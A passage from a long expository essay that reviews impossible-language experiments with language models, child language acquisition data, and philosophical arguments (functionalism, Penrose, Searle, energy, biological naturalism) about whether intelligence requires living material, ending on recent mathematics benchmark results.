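Here N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the network assigned to each token wᵢ given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 20 means the network was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

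Perplexity fell fastest and furthest on ordinary English. It was highest for random order, then for orders fixed by sentence length. Rearranging small groups of tokens raised perplexity less than rearranging large ones. Reversal and word hop made little difference to overall perplexity, but word hop changes only how English marks certain verbs, which hardly affects the prediction of most words.

The researchers therefore measured the surprisal of the special character alone. Surprisal is −log₂ p, so a token with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits. The character had a lower surprisal when it came straight after the verb than when it came four words later, so the counting rule was harder to learn. The networks still learned it to some extent, and they did better when the rule counted tokens than when it counted words.

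They also swapped a network's internal values between the singular and plural versions of a sentence to find which values controlled its choice of character. The networks tracked the subject's number in much the same way whether the character came after the verb or four words later. This mechanism began working almost perfectly earlier in training with the natural rule than with the other rule.

### Why some altered languages are harder

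If someone could undo an alteration f and recover the original sentence, the altered language contains exactly as much information as English:

H(f(X)) = H(X)

where H is the average information in a sentence X. A perfect predictor would find the two equally easy, as Richard Futrell, one of Kallini's co-authors, told Quanta Magazine. When a real network does worse on the altered language, the cause must be something about the network, its training or the limited amount of text.

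Random order is different because nobody can undo it. Nine different tokens can appear in 9! = 362,880 orders, so shuffling them at random adds as much as 18.5 bits of information that no learner could predict. The network's difficulty with this language therefore doesn't show whether its preferences resemble a child's.

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, make a similar objection. They add that when each sentence length has its own word order, the network effectively has to learn many languages at once, which would be hard whichever theory is right. They point out that several of the other impossible languages were almost as easy to learn as English, and conclude that language models lack the inborn biases that help children learn language.

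The two sides are partly addressing different claims. Kallini and colleagues showed that GPT-2 does not learn every language with equal ease, contrary to the 2023 essay. To make their case, Bowers and Mitchell need only one language that a network learns easily and a child could not learn at all. Researchers cannot test whether a child could learn such a language, because raising children on an impossible language would be unethical.

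Complete reversal is also a poor example of an impossible language. It keeps the words of each phrase together, and in Chomsky's theory Merge forms unordered sets, so mirror-image English would have the same underlying structure as English, although a pronoun would often come before the name it refers to. Reversing only part of a sentence is a better test because it breaks phrases apart.

The linguist Tim Hunter has proposed comparing word hop with an invented language that is more like real languages but that he expects to be harder for networks to learn. He argues that the experiments need to include rules based on phrases, since Chomsky's claim is about structure. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) objects that Kallini and colleagues ranked their languages arbitrarily, without a measure of how impossible each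 one is, and argues that strong claims on either side are premature.

### Languages other than English

In *Anything Goes?* (2025), Yang, Aoyama and colleagues trained GPT-2 small networks on 12 languages from four families and on altered versions of each. They used translations of the same sentences, about 10 million words in English, so that each network received the same content. In 11 of the languages, the real version had a lower average perplexity than every altered version throughout training. In Italian, swapping each pair of neighbouring tokens produced a slightly lower perplexity, but the difference could have been due to chance.

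The separation was less clear when they pooled the languages. Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexities than English with its tokens rearranged in groups of three. A classifier that used perplexity to separate real from impossible languages scored 0.75, where 1 would be perfect. This is a demanding test, since real languages differ in perplexity for reasons that may be unrelated to whether a child can learn them.

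Yang and colleagues also tried orders of noun, adjective, number and determiner that linguists have never found in a real language. Perplexity did not distinguish these orders from those that do occur, but a test of how well the networks generalised did distinguish them. They conclude that GPT-2 has some human-like biases, but that these are weaker than people's.

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, found that GPT-2 did not learn real languages more easily overall than altered ones. They trained it on Wikipedia text in nine languages and on six altered versions of each. The real language was easier in 28 of the 54 comparisons, close to the 27 expected by chance (p = 0.892).

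Swapping neighbouring tokens made eight of the nine languages harder, but complete reversal and exchanging the first and third tokens of each sentence each made only two harder. The exchange moves just two tokens, so most of the sentence stays as predictable as before.

The two studies divided text into tokens differently and used different training settings. Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that these choices could have changed the results, but argue that a good test of learning biases should not be so sensitive to them. That criticism is fair, but it also applies to their own negative result. The experiments agree most on alterations that separate many words from their usual neighbours, which usually make learning harder for GPT-2.

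### Larger and older networks

GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion weights. The table shows how much perplexity rose when the researchers altered English.

| Alteration | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 84% | 92% | 39% |
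| Order fixed by length | 58% | 37% | 17% |
| Every other token first | 30% | 15% | 10% |
| Partial reversal | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| Word hop | 33% | 13% | 1% |

The increase was smallest in the largest model for every reversible alteration. Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on meaning and less on grammatical form, and that their results favour Chomsky's side of the argument.

However, the larger models had already learned from a great deal of ordinary text before this training. They may have needed only to learn how each altered language related to the English they had already learned, which is easier than learning it from scratch. The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of size, but it suggests that a preference found in GPT-2 small may be too weak to matter in a modern chatbot.

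Random order was the exception, with the increase rising from 34% in the smallest Qwen model to 39% in the largest. Jia and colleagues attribute this to the loss of meaning. A simpler explanation is that a better model gains more from the regular order of English, and a random order has no regularity for it to use.

A network's design matters as well as its size. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, Wang and Ma (2026) trained GPT-2 small and a recurrent network called an LSTM on English, reversed English and a language in which the position of "NOT" depended on the number of words in the sentence. "NOT" went at the front if the number was even and at the end if it was odd, as in "The girl is given cats NOT".

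They reported loss, the natural logarithm of perplexity. On 10,000 simple sentences, GPT-2's final loss was 0.83 for English, 1.63 for the negation rule and 1.81 for reversed English. On the same 100-million-word collection that Kallini and colleagues used, its loss was slightly lower for the negation rule (2.73) than for English (2.81). Reversed English was still harder, with a loss of 3.54, or a perplexity of about 34 compared with 17 for English. The LSTM's results differed much less between languages.

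Wang and Ma trained only one network for each condition, so chance could account for some of these differences. Their result for reversal also conflicts with those of Jia and of Ziv and their colleagues, who found that GPT-2 learned reversed order about as easily as ordinary order. The contrast between the two designs is more credible because it fits Mitchell and Bowers's earlier finding that recurrent networks performed well on impossible languages.

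### How much language a child hears

Yang and colleagues equate 10 million words with what a child hears in the first two to five years of life, or 2 to 5 million words a year. The most advanced language models train on trillions of words. At 5 million words a year, a child would need 200,000 years to hear one trillion.

The BabyLM challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, asks researchers to train models on amounts of text closer to what a child encounters. Its main tracks allow 10 million or 100 million words. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) review the best entries and related experiments. They conclude that models trained on realistic amounts and kinds of language generally do not reach human performance on tests of grammar.

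Most of these tests use minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical respect. A model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. People can also judge a single sentence without seeing an alternative, which is harder, so even a high score would not prove that a model knows grammar as well as a person does.

In the 2025 competition, the winning model trained on 10 million words learned by predicting hidden words from the text on both sides. Easy words were hidden less often as training went on, which focused training on difficult ones. The best entry trained on 100 million words used a related method. Arranging the text by hand from simple to complex had not reliably improved results in earlier competitions, but methods that adjust the training to the model's progress have had a substantial effect.

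The competition still allows models more practice than a child gets. Since 2025, it has limited them to ten passes through the text, but ten passes through 100 million words is a billion words, which a child hearing 5 million words a year would take 200 years to hear. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the rules do not limit computation. The 2026 competition keeps the ten-pass limit and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

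Much of the text is also unlike what children hear. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39% of the first competition's text was developmentally plausible, and the rest included sources such as Wikipedia. Among models trained on 10 million words, the 2025 winner used no speech addressed to children. Bazin and colleagues found that using more child-like text had mixed effects on grammar scores, so the mismatch with children's input probably does not explain the whole gap.

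In other ways, children have an advantage over these models. Parents point, gesture and talk about objects that the child can see, while the standard models receive only text. Unlike these models, a child's brain also does not start with random weights. In Shuvaev and colleagues' experiments, a compact artificial genome greatly reduced the training that a network needed for a new set of pictures. The human genome could similarly greatly reduce the experience that a child needs, whether or not it contains instructions specific to language.

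### Sentences that children rarely hear

The linguist Roni Katzir and his colleagues Nur Lan and Emmanuel Chemla have used language models to defend the poverty of the stimulus argument. Tel Aviv University's *New article by Prof. Roni Katzir* (2026) summarises their paper, which is about how words such as "what" and "which" move to the front of a question.

English speakers accept "Which report did Mary file without reading?", where both "file" and "reading" lack an object. They reject "Which report did Mary leave without reading it and file?", which breaks the pattern. Linguists call the missing object of "reading" a parasitic gap because it normally depends on the missing object of "file". A related pattern, across-the-board movement, occurs in "What did Mary buy and John sell?" Both verbs must lack an object, so "What did Mary buy and John sell the car?" is wrong.

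An earlier study by Ethan Wilcox, Futrell and Roger Levy concluded that neural networks learn the rules for such questions from text, which would undermine the argument for innate knowledge in this area. Katzir and colleagues tested parasitic gaps and across-the-board movement, and argue that current networks do not come close to learning these rules from about as much language as a child hears. A related paper, *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025), tested eight models on the same two patterns and reached a similar conclusion.

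Katzir and colleagues then added extra examples of both patterns to one model's training text, and its performance improved considerably. They tentatively conclude that ordinary text contains too few examples for the model to learn the patterns well, which supports the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

This is better evidence than counting sentences in a newspaper, as Pullum and Scholz did, because it tests what a particular learner can get from the text. But it shows only that the text was too poor for these networks. Children might succeed because they have inborn knowledge of grammar or because they have a more effective general way of learning, and the experiment doesn't show which. It is some evidence against the view that predicting text alone is enough to explain how children learn.

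### The dispute in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*

In an article for the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* that drew 25 commentaries, Futrell and the linguist Kyle Mahowald, another of Kallini's co-authors, argued for studying language models. Their reply to the commentaries, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026), describes their position as a middle ground. They think language models can suggest how a brain might learn and represent grammar, but cannot replace linguistic theories, which still give the best account of what speakers know.

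In a July 2026 commentary, Johan Bolhuis and colleagues call language models "useless for linguistics". They argue that the models calculate probabilities, need vast amounts of data and work on strings of words, whereas human language depends on an internal system that builds nested structures of thought. This system, they say, develops with very little input and readily distinguishes real languages from impossible ones.

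Futrell and Mahowald reply that the conclusion does not follow even if all of this is true of the human mind. A system that learns from strings can represent more than strings, just as a child who learns from sounds comes to know more than sounds. A probabilistic system can also have nested structure, as a context-free grammar does when linguists attach a probability to each of its rules.

Experiments can test whether language models contain such structure. Futrell and Mahowald cite studies in which researchers changed a model's internal states and observed the effect on its output, as Kallini and colleagues did with singular and plural subjects. Futrell and Mahowald accept that the models sometimes analyse sentences incorrectly and do not always generalise as people do.

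Researchers also disagree about what counts as knowing a grammar. One study asked models to suppose that "glart" could mean both a kind of alien and the act of pleasing, and then to say whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" was grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald, both language scientists, were not sure how to answer. They regard this as a test of reasoning about language, which many fluent speakers would fail.

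Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, makes a similar point about children, who use language in sophisticated ways before they can explain which sentences are grammatical. He adds that language models without further training seem unable to state such judgements, even though the probabilities they assign reflect grammaticality. A wrong answer to a direct question about grammaticality is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the grammar.

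Bolhuis and colleagues have a stronger case about data, since no network in these studies has acquired a child's full command of grammar from a child's experience. Futrell and Mahowald answer that critics should not treat the limits of present research as permanent. That is reasonable, but it is a hope about future models. Until someone builds a model that can learn grammar as efficiently as children do, their efficiency remains unexplained.

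### Architecture as inductive bias

Language models are not blank slates, though they are sometimes described that way, because no learner can be completely neutral. Bowers and Mitchell cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that a method that learns some kinds of data well must do badly on others. A network's design and training method make some patterns easier for it to learn than others, so it has an inductive bias before it is trained on any text.

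Kallini and colleagues think GPT-2's bias comes largely from information locality, the tendency for words that help predict each other to appear close together. GPT-2 learns by predicting each token from the ones before it, which favours languages with this property. People also process speech as it arrives, and may favour such languages for a similar reason. This could explain part of what human languages have in common without assuming any inborn knowledge of grammar.

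The training task can change which rule a network learns for forming questions. Futrell and Mahowald describe an experiment in which recurrent networks trained to turn statements into questions learned the word-order rule that children avoid. In a later study, other researchers trained models on the same data with a more realistic task, and the models learned the structural rule. Because the data were the same, the difference must have come from how the networks learned.

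A language model also starts with a bias toward nearby information, which did not come from its data. This weakens Piantadosi's case against innateness in general. Engineers kept the transformer partly because it worked so well on text, much as natural selection might preserve a brain that learned language well. But that does not show the bias is specific to language. Chomsky's stronger claim requires inborn mechanisms that serve only language, and a preference for nearby information could help with many kinds of data.

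In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, Kallini and Potts (2025) propose changing the networks so that their biases match people's more closely. For example, many current models effectively have perfect memory for long passages, so researchers could restrict that memory and see whether impossible languages become harder to learn. Bowers and Mitchell report that one attempt to build something like Universal Grammar into a network did not make learning much more efficient.

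If a later attempt worked, the network would learn a language from about as many words as a child hears, and would fail to learn languages that children could not learn. This would strongly support Chomsky's account of the human mind. Because the network is a computer program, it would also show that the inborn part of language can run without neurons.

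## Whether intelligence depends on living material

Crows, octopuses and people with unusual brains all think with living cells, so they cannot show whether intelligence could exist in another medium. The answer depends on what a mind is and what neurons and computers can do. Several of the best-known objections to thinking machines are about understanding or consciousness, and do not settle what a machine could do. Other critics accept that an intelligent machine is possible but expect it to be very expensive to run.

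### Functionalism and multiple realisability

In the 1950s, some philosophers proposed that each type of mental state is a type of brain state, just as water is H₂O. On this identity theory, a creature that lacks the right brain state cannot be in pain. *Multiple Realizability* (Polger, 2024) describes Hilary Putnam's 1967 attack on the theory. Putnam argued that mammals, reptiles and molluscs all seem to feel hunger and pain, but their brains are so different that they probably share no single brain state. He thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that some mental states occur in physically different forms.

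Putnam's alternative was functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does. Pain, for example, is the state that injury causes and that leads to wincing and a wish for it to stop. *On Multiple Realization* (Blog of the APA, 2017) explains that functionalists can hold that every mind is physical. They can also hold that different physical systems can have the same mental state, an idea called multiple realisability. Software is the usual comparison, because the same program can run on chips of different designs.

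Functionalism implies that anything with the right functions has a mind, but not that silicon can perform those functions. Putnam's animals are not evidence that it can, since they all have neurons. To conclude from functionalism that a computer could think, one also has to assume that none of the necessary functions depends on something only living cells can do.

Polger and Shapiro think that real cases of multiple realisation are rare, and they reject the rewired ferrets as an example. Mallatt and Feinberg list Polger and Shapiro's conditions for a real case. The two systems must have the same capacity, their mechanisms must differ, and the differing parts must be what gives each system that capacity. The difference must also be greater than the ordinary variation within one kind, so two people whose synapses differ do not count.

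Memory in people and bees might qualify, since people rely on the hippocampus and bees on structures called mushroom bodies. But Polger and Shapiro divide memory into several kinds, such as memory for facts and memory for skills, which makes it harder to say that two species share the same one. Mallatt and Feinberg reply that all these kinds involve storing and recalling information. *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, by the philosopher Rosa Cao (2022), describes a related objection by William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale. If "pain" is a broad enough category to cover people and octopuses, an equally broad description of their brains may show that the brains have a lot in common too.

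These objections weaken Putnam's claim about probability, but they don't show that a mind without neurons is impossible, because silicon chips were never available to natural selection. Polger and Shapiro mainly argue about whether psychology can ignore neuroscience, and they allow that multiple realisation sometimes occurs.

Some narrow abilities clearly do not depend on living material. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (Klatzmann and Doerig, 2026) gives the example of adding whole numbers, which people do with neurons and calculators do without them. Cao warns that two systems can reach the same answer by different processes, so a shared answer is not evidence of a shared mental process. That difference matters for a theory of the human mind, but much less for human-level intelligence, which depends only on what a system can do.

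### Replacing neurons one at a time

One thought experiment is meant to show that silicon could take over all of a brain's functions. A surgeon replaces one neuron with a chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals as before, so the person's behaviour doesn't change. The surgeon then replaces the remaining neurons one by one. No single replacement changes the person's behaviour, so the person with a silicon brain still talks and solves problems as before.

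The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn published a version of this argument in 1980. Chalmers later used a similar one to argue that consciousness would survive the replacement too. The argument about intelligence doesn't depend on that conclusion, only on the assumption that a chip can reproduce everything a neuron does that matters for how the rest of the brain works.

#### How complex one neuron is

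Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured part of what such a chip would have to do. They used a detailed computer model of a large neuron from a rat's cortex. The model includes the neuron's dendrites (the branches that receive input) and 12 kinds of ion channel (the pores that let charged particles through the membrane). They gave the model random input and trained artificial neural networks to predict whether it would fire in each millisecond.

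A network needed only one hidden unit to imitate a much simpler model neuron, which just adds up its inputs and fires when they reach a threshold. Imitating the realistic model took seven layers of 128 units each. Given a millisecond in which the realistic model neuron fired and one in which it did not, this larger network rated firing as more likely in the first about 99% of the time. According to the version published in 2021, five to eight layers are necessary. The total is 600 to 900 artificial neurons for one real one, according to *In the Spotlight* from ELSC, the Hebrew University's brain research centre.

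Much of this complexity came from NMDA receptors, channels whose response depends on the voltage around them. These receptors let nearby synapses affect one another. Without them, a network with one hidden layer could imitate the neuron.

The number of layers needed also depends on how closely the network must imitate the neuron. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, a 2003 study by Poirazi and Mel used two layers to predict a similar neuron's output. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that Beniaguev and colleagues' networks performed nearly as well with four layers as with seven. Beniaguev and colleagues call their estimate an upper bound because a smaller network might perform just as well.

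In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) described a smaller network that predicted the neuron's firing as accurately as the original, with 53,000 weights instead of about 10 million. Their network has an internal memory that fades over time, as a neuron's voltage does. A version that grouped neighbouring synapses into branches needed only about 8,000 weights.

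This work shows that a real neuron can do much more than a single unit in an artificial network, so anyone who treats the two as equal will underestimate the computing power needed to imitate a brain. But a computer did the neuron's work in every one of these experiments, so the results do not suggest that this work is beyond computers. Beniaguev and colleagues report that their network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed model it imitated. A brain may also not need all this complexity to be intelligent.

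However, the networks imitated a computer model of a neuron that received random input and could not learn. The model leaves out a great deal that a living neuron does.

#### Whether a substitute would have to be a neuron

Cao bases her objection on these other activities. Neurons respond to nitric oxide, a gas that spreads through the surrounding tissue instead of crossing a synapse. Astrocytes, another type of brain cell, help regulate synapses and influence how fruit flies react when startled. ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, also acts as a signal between them. A neuron also changes as it works, so a substitute would have to change in the same way to keep responding correctly.

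Evolution has mixed the brain's metabolism and its information processing so thoroughly that Cao doubts anyone could copy one without the other. A chip that did all of a neuron's jobs might have to be nearly a neuron. In her example, the brain's greyish-pink colour has no function, but probably no set of green materials could do everything a brain does.

Cao doubts that the laws of nature allow anything very different from a brain to reproduce all of the brain's mental functions, so her objection is about possibility as well as practicality. She is not making a claim about consciousness, and she is agnostic, or even optimistic, about machines that reproduce narrow abilities under restricted conditions.

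One reply, which Cao attributes to Mazviita Chirimuuta, is that living tissue changes constantly at small scales while keeping the same larger patterns, much as a tornado keeps its shape while the air in it moves. If thought depends on the larger patterns, a substitute could leave out much of the chemistry. Cao is less confident that such patterns could exist in other materials.

Her objection is also stronger against replacing neurons than against building a new machine. A chip inside a living brain has to work with neighbouring cells that use nitric oxide and ATP, but a machine with no living parts does not. Its designers need to reproduce what the brain can do, and they can divide the work among its parts differently. The replacement argument is therefore weaker than it first looks, but an intelligent machine could be possible even if that argument fails.

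### Simulating the brain's physics

Simulating everything a neuron does could avoid the problem of deciding which of its activities matter. The computer would calculate how every part of a brain changes from moment to moment and send the results to a robot body or a screen. A simulation that started from the state of an adult brain would not need the long process of growth that Hiesinger considers essential. This argument assumes that a computer can calculate the relevant physics accurately enough.

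One reason for doubt is that digital computers store numbers with limited precision, while voltages and chemical concentrations vary continuously. In a chaotic system, a small initial error ε₀ grows roughly as

ε(t) ≈ ε₀ × e^(λt)

where t is time and λ sets how fast errors grow. If Δ is the largest error anyone can accept, the prediction is useful until about

t = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/ε₀)

In a chaotic system, each extra decimal place of precision extends an accurate prediction by only the same fixed amount of time. If the brain is chaotic, no digital computer could predict a particular person's behaviour indefinitely.

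Klatzmann and Doerig reply that the weather is chaotic too. Computers can't forecast particular days far ahead, but they can still simulate how hurricanes form and how large and fast they become. Klatzmann and Doerig are discussing consciousness, but their point applies even better to intelligence. A simulated engineer would only have to be as good at engineering as the original, even if the two didn't say the same words at the same moment.

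Critics often say that a simulated hurricane doesn't make anyone wet. A comment in *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* replies that a simulated calculator really does add. Solving a problem is more like adding than raining, because the result is information, and people can use a correct answer wherever it comes from. The hurricane objection is stronger against the claim that a simulation would feel something.

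The computing power required is a more serious difficulty. Cao points out that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation. Simulating a whole brain at that level might take more time and space than are physically available, which would make it impossible in practice even though an ideal computer could do it. A less detailed simulation would need much less computation, but its designers would again have to decide what they can leave out.

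### Penrose and non-computable physics

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose rejects the assumption that a computer could simulate the brain. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he uses a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 to argue that human understanding depends on physical processes that no computer can calculate.

Let F be any consistent set of mechanical rules that can prove the basic facts of arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct a statement G that in effect means "F cannot prove this statement". Because F is consistent, G is true, but F cannot prove it. Penrose argues that a human mathematician can nevertheless see that G is true, so the mathematician cannot just be following F. Since F could be any program, he concludes that human mathematical understanding is not a program.

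The usual reply is that Gödel's theorem gives the mathematician only

Con(F) → G

where Con(F) means that F is consistent. F can prove this too. To do better than F, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. If F described everything the mathematician's own brain could do, it would be immensely complicated, and nobody could be sure that it was free of contradictions. People do make mistakes in mathematics. Turing had already objected in 1950 that nobody had proved the human intellect to be free of the limits that apply to machines.

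Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that the missing physics involves quantum effects in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that the necessary quantum states would last no longer than about 10⁻¹³ seconds, while neurons work in milliseconds, 10 billion times longer. Hameroff and colleagues disputed Tegmark's assumptions and calculated longer times, but most neuroscientists do not think the brain relies on such effects.

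Penrose thinks that genuine intelligence requires understanding, and that understanding requires consciousness. If he is right, there is a limit to what computers can do, however powerful they are. But intelligence still might not require living material. A machine that used the same physics as the brain would not be an ordinary computer, and Gödel's theorem would not rule it out.

### Energy

In 2022, the philosopher Paul Thagard argued against substrate independence on the grounds that thinking needs energy:

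1. Real-world information processing depends on energy.
2. Energy depends on material substrates.
3. Information processing therefore depends on material substrates.
4. Substrate independence is therefore false.

Abstract models of computation leave out energy, but every real brain and computer needs it. The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Thagard cites an estimate by Chris Eliasmith and Terrence Stewart that an artificial network the size of a human brain would need half a gigawatt on the computers of the time, as much power as 25 million brains use.

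Such estimates depend heavily on what the computer has to imitate. Suppose that each of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons needs a network like the smallest one Spieler and colleagues built, which has 8,000 weights, and that the computer uses every weight once per millisecond. The computer would then do about 7 × 10¹⁷ multiplications per second. One of today's most powerful AI processors can do roughly 10¹⁵ per second and uses about 1,000 watts, so imitating the brain this way would take about 700 processors and 700 kilowatts, or 35,000 times as much power as a brain uses.

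With the earlier network of 10 million weights, the same calculation gives 860 megawatts. Both calculations assume the same hardware, so the difference comes entirely from a better imitation of the neuron. Both figures leave out the power needed to move data between processors, which could be large. They also treat every neuron as a large cortical cell, although most of the brain's neurons are tiny cells in the cerebellum.

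Special hardware can reduce energy use further. Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain by using many small processors that are active only when they have a signal to send. IBM's TrueNorth chip has a million artificial neurons and uses 70 milliwatts. At that rate, 86 billion artificial neurons, about the number of neurons in a human brain, would need about 6 kilowatts. That is 300 times as much as a brain uses, though each artificial neuron is far simpler than a real one.

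These comparisons show that brains are very efficient, but they don't establish Thagard's conclusion that substrate independence is false, because two machines can do the same task even if one uses a thousand times as much power. Thagard acknowledges that his argument is not strictly deductive, since "depends on" may not carry over from one step to the next. He also says it doesn't show that artificial intelligence is impossible.

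Energy limits can affect what a system can do as well as its running costs. A system without enough power to think quickly may be unable to do some tasks at all, such as recognising a predator in time to escape. This limit is severe for an animal that has to find its own food but much weaker for a computer connected to a power station.

The brain has no clear division between software and hardware. *Is the mind a program?* suggests two reasons: keeping them separate uses extra energy, and evolution builds new mechanisms out of whatever is already there. If this is right, the brain's close connection between thought and chemistry may be a way of saving energy rather than a requirement for intelligence.

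Thagard also uses energy to criticise the neuron replacement argument. Surgeons first implanted the Jarvik artificial heart in a person in 1982, but decades later artificial hearts were still temporary replacements, partly because of problems with durability and power supply. Silicon neurons would face similar difficulties inside a skull. However, artificial hearts do pump blood. Their history shows how hard it is to make a machine work inside a living body, and a computer in a data centre does not have to work inside one.

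### Searle and understanding

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle published his Chinese room argument, which imagines a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the person uses the rules to choose which characters to pass back. The answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle argues that the person is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, and still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, however good the program is.

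The most common reply is that understanding might belong to the whole system, which includes the rulebook and the person's notes as well as the person. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside the person, who still would not understand Chinese. His critics respond that the memorised program might understand Chinese even if the person running it did not.

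The argument relies on our intuition about a person following a manageable set of instructions, and that intuition may be a poor guide to real programs. A language model with 100 billion weights does roughly 100 billion multiplications for each short piece of text it produces. A person doing one multiplication per second would need more than 3,000 years to produce the first piece.

Searle also considered a program that simulates the neurons of a Chinese speaker. He imagined a person opening and closing valves in water pipes connected like those neurons, and said there would still be no understanding. Pylyshyn replied with his story about replacing neurons with chips. If Searle were right, the patient would keep talking normally while the words gradually stopped meaning anything to them.

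Searle granted that the Chinese room answers as well as a person, so his argument places no limit on what a machine could do. On Chalmers's definition of intelligence, the room could be intelligent even if nothing in it understands Chinese. Searle also did not think that only living things could understand. He regarded the brain as a kind of machine and accepted that an artificial system with the brain's causal powers could think, but he did not identify those powers.

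### Metabolism and life

Other philosophers and neuroscientists look for those powers in the processes that keep an organism alive. Godfrey-Smith argues in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* that metabolism matters to the mind, even though the idea of life has seemed less useful for explaining it as biologists have come to understand living things. The reactions that keep a cell alive take place among molecules in constant random motion, and nervous systems evolved from cells that already worked this way. A computer's components work very differently, so he doubts the functionalist idea that minds could easily exist in other materials. He is mainly trying to explain subjective experience.

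The neuroscientist Anil Seth made a similar case in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), arguing that consciousness depends on being a living organism. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises his view as the idea that consciousness helps to regulate a vulnerable body that has to keep itself in existence. Seth thinks conscious AI is unlikely on the present course but would become more plausible if AI became more like a brain or a living thing. His argument is about consciousness and does not address whether machines can be intelligent.

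#### Two kinds of biological claim

Klatzmann and Doerig divide claims like Seth's into two types. According to Type A claims, a machine that processed information exactly as a brain does would still not be conscious if it were made of the wrong material. They argue that nobody could test this. If surgeons replaced part of a patient's brain with an equivalent chip, the patient would behave the same in every experiment and still report being conscious.

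Type B claims hold that living tissue can process information in ways that no machine can match, and that consciousness depends on this ability. Researchers can test these claims, but supporters have to show both that some feature is unique to living things and that consciousness depends on it. Klatzmann and Doerig know of no feature that meets both conditions. For example, experiments have linked consciousness to the way dendrites combine their inputs, but nobody has shown that a machine could not combine inputs the same way.

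A Type A claim has no bearing on intelligence, because its supporters accept that a machine could do everything the brain does. A Type B claim could be a real obstacle to machine intelligence, but its supporters would have to identify a human ability that depends on a process found only in living things.

#### Whether the features belong only to living things

Several replies to Seth focus on whether the features he discusses are unique to life. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, considers biological naturalism necessary to research on AI consciousness but argues that most of these features might also occur in nonliving systems. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that if consciousness depends on certain causal powers, a different material might have the same powers. On that interpretation, biological naturalism is a form of functionalism.

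The same paper describes Milinkovic and Aru's proposal that consciousness may need a biological style of computation. In a brain, processes at every scale, from single ion channels to activity across the whole brain, affect one another and depend on metabolism. In an ordinary computer, the program is separate from the hardware. Milinkovic and Aru say that a material other than living tissue could in principle support the biological style of computation. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) similarly argues that researchers should judge neuromorphic and analogue machines on their own merits instead of assuming they share the limits of ordinary digital computers.

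Another possibility is to define life more broadly. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) suggests asking whether a system maintains itself as a distinct unit, rather than whether it is made of familiar biological material. By that standard, an artificial system might count as alive. This would make Seth's view easier to reconcile with conscious machines, but partly by changing what "alive" means.

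#### Whether intelligence needs hunger

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, drawing on ideas from the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, made the argument of this kind that comes closest to a claim about intelligence. *Questioning Computationalism* explains that Dennett compared the brain to a capitalist economy in which neurons have to work for their food. He suggested that this competition for energy may be essential to intelligence.

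The post's author at first found this baffling, because programmers can simulate competition in software. Genetic algorithms have done so for decades by making candidate solutions compete and keeping the best ones. A computer can therefore have competition without real hunger. If real hunger matters, there should be some intellectual task that a system without a metabolism cannot learn, but Dennett's suggestion does not specify one. The performance of existing AI systems can help test this, because none of them has to find its own food.

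## What existing AI systems show

Today's AI systems have no living cells, so any intellectual task they complete does not require human biology. The most capable systems are language models that developers have trained further to reason at length, use software and work through many steps. By November 2026, the best of them had matched or outperformed people on several tests designed to expose the weaknesses of AI, but they were still unreliable at some ordinary office work.

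### Mathematics and long tasks

FrontierMath is a collection of mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its hardest group, Tier 4, is at the level of professional research. When Epoch released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of it. Epoch later found errors in many FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems. In September 2026, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 98%. These scores come from different versions of the test, but the corrections cannot account for most of the rise.

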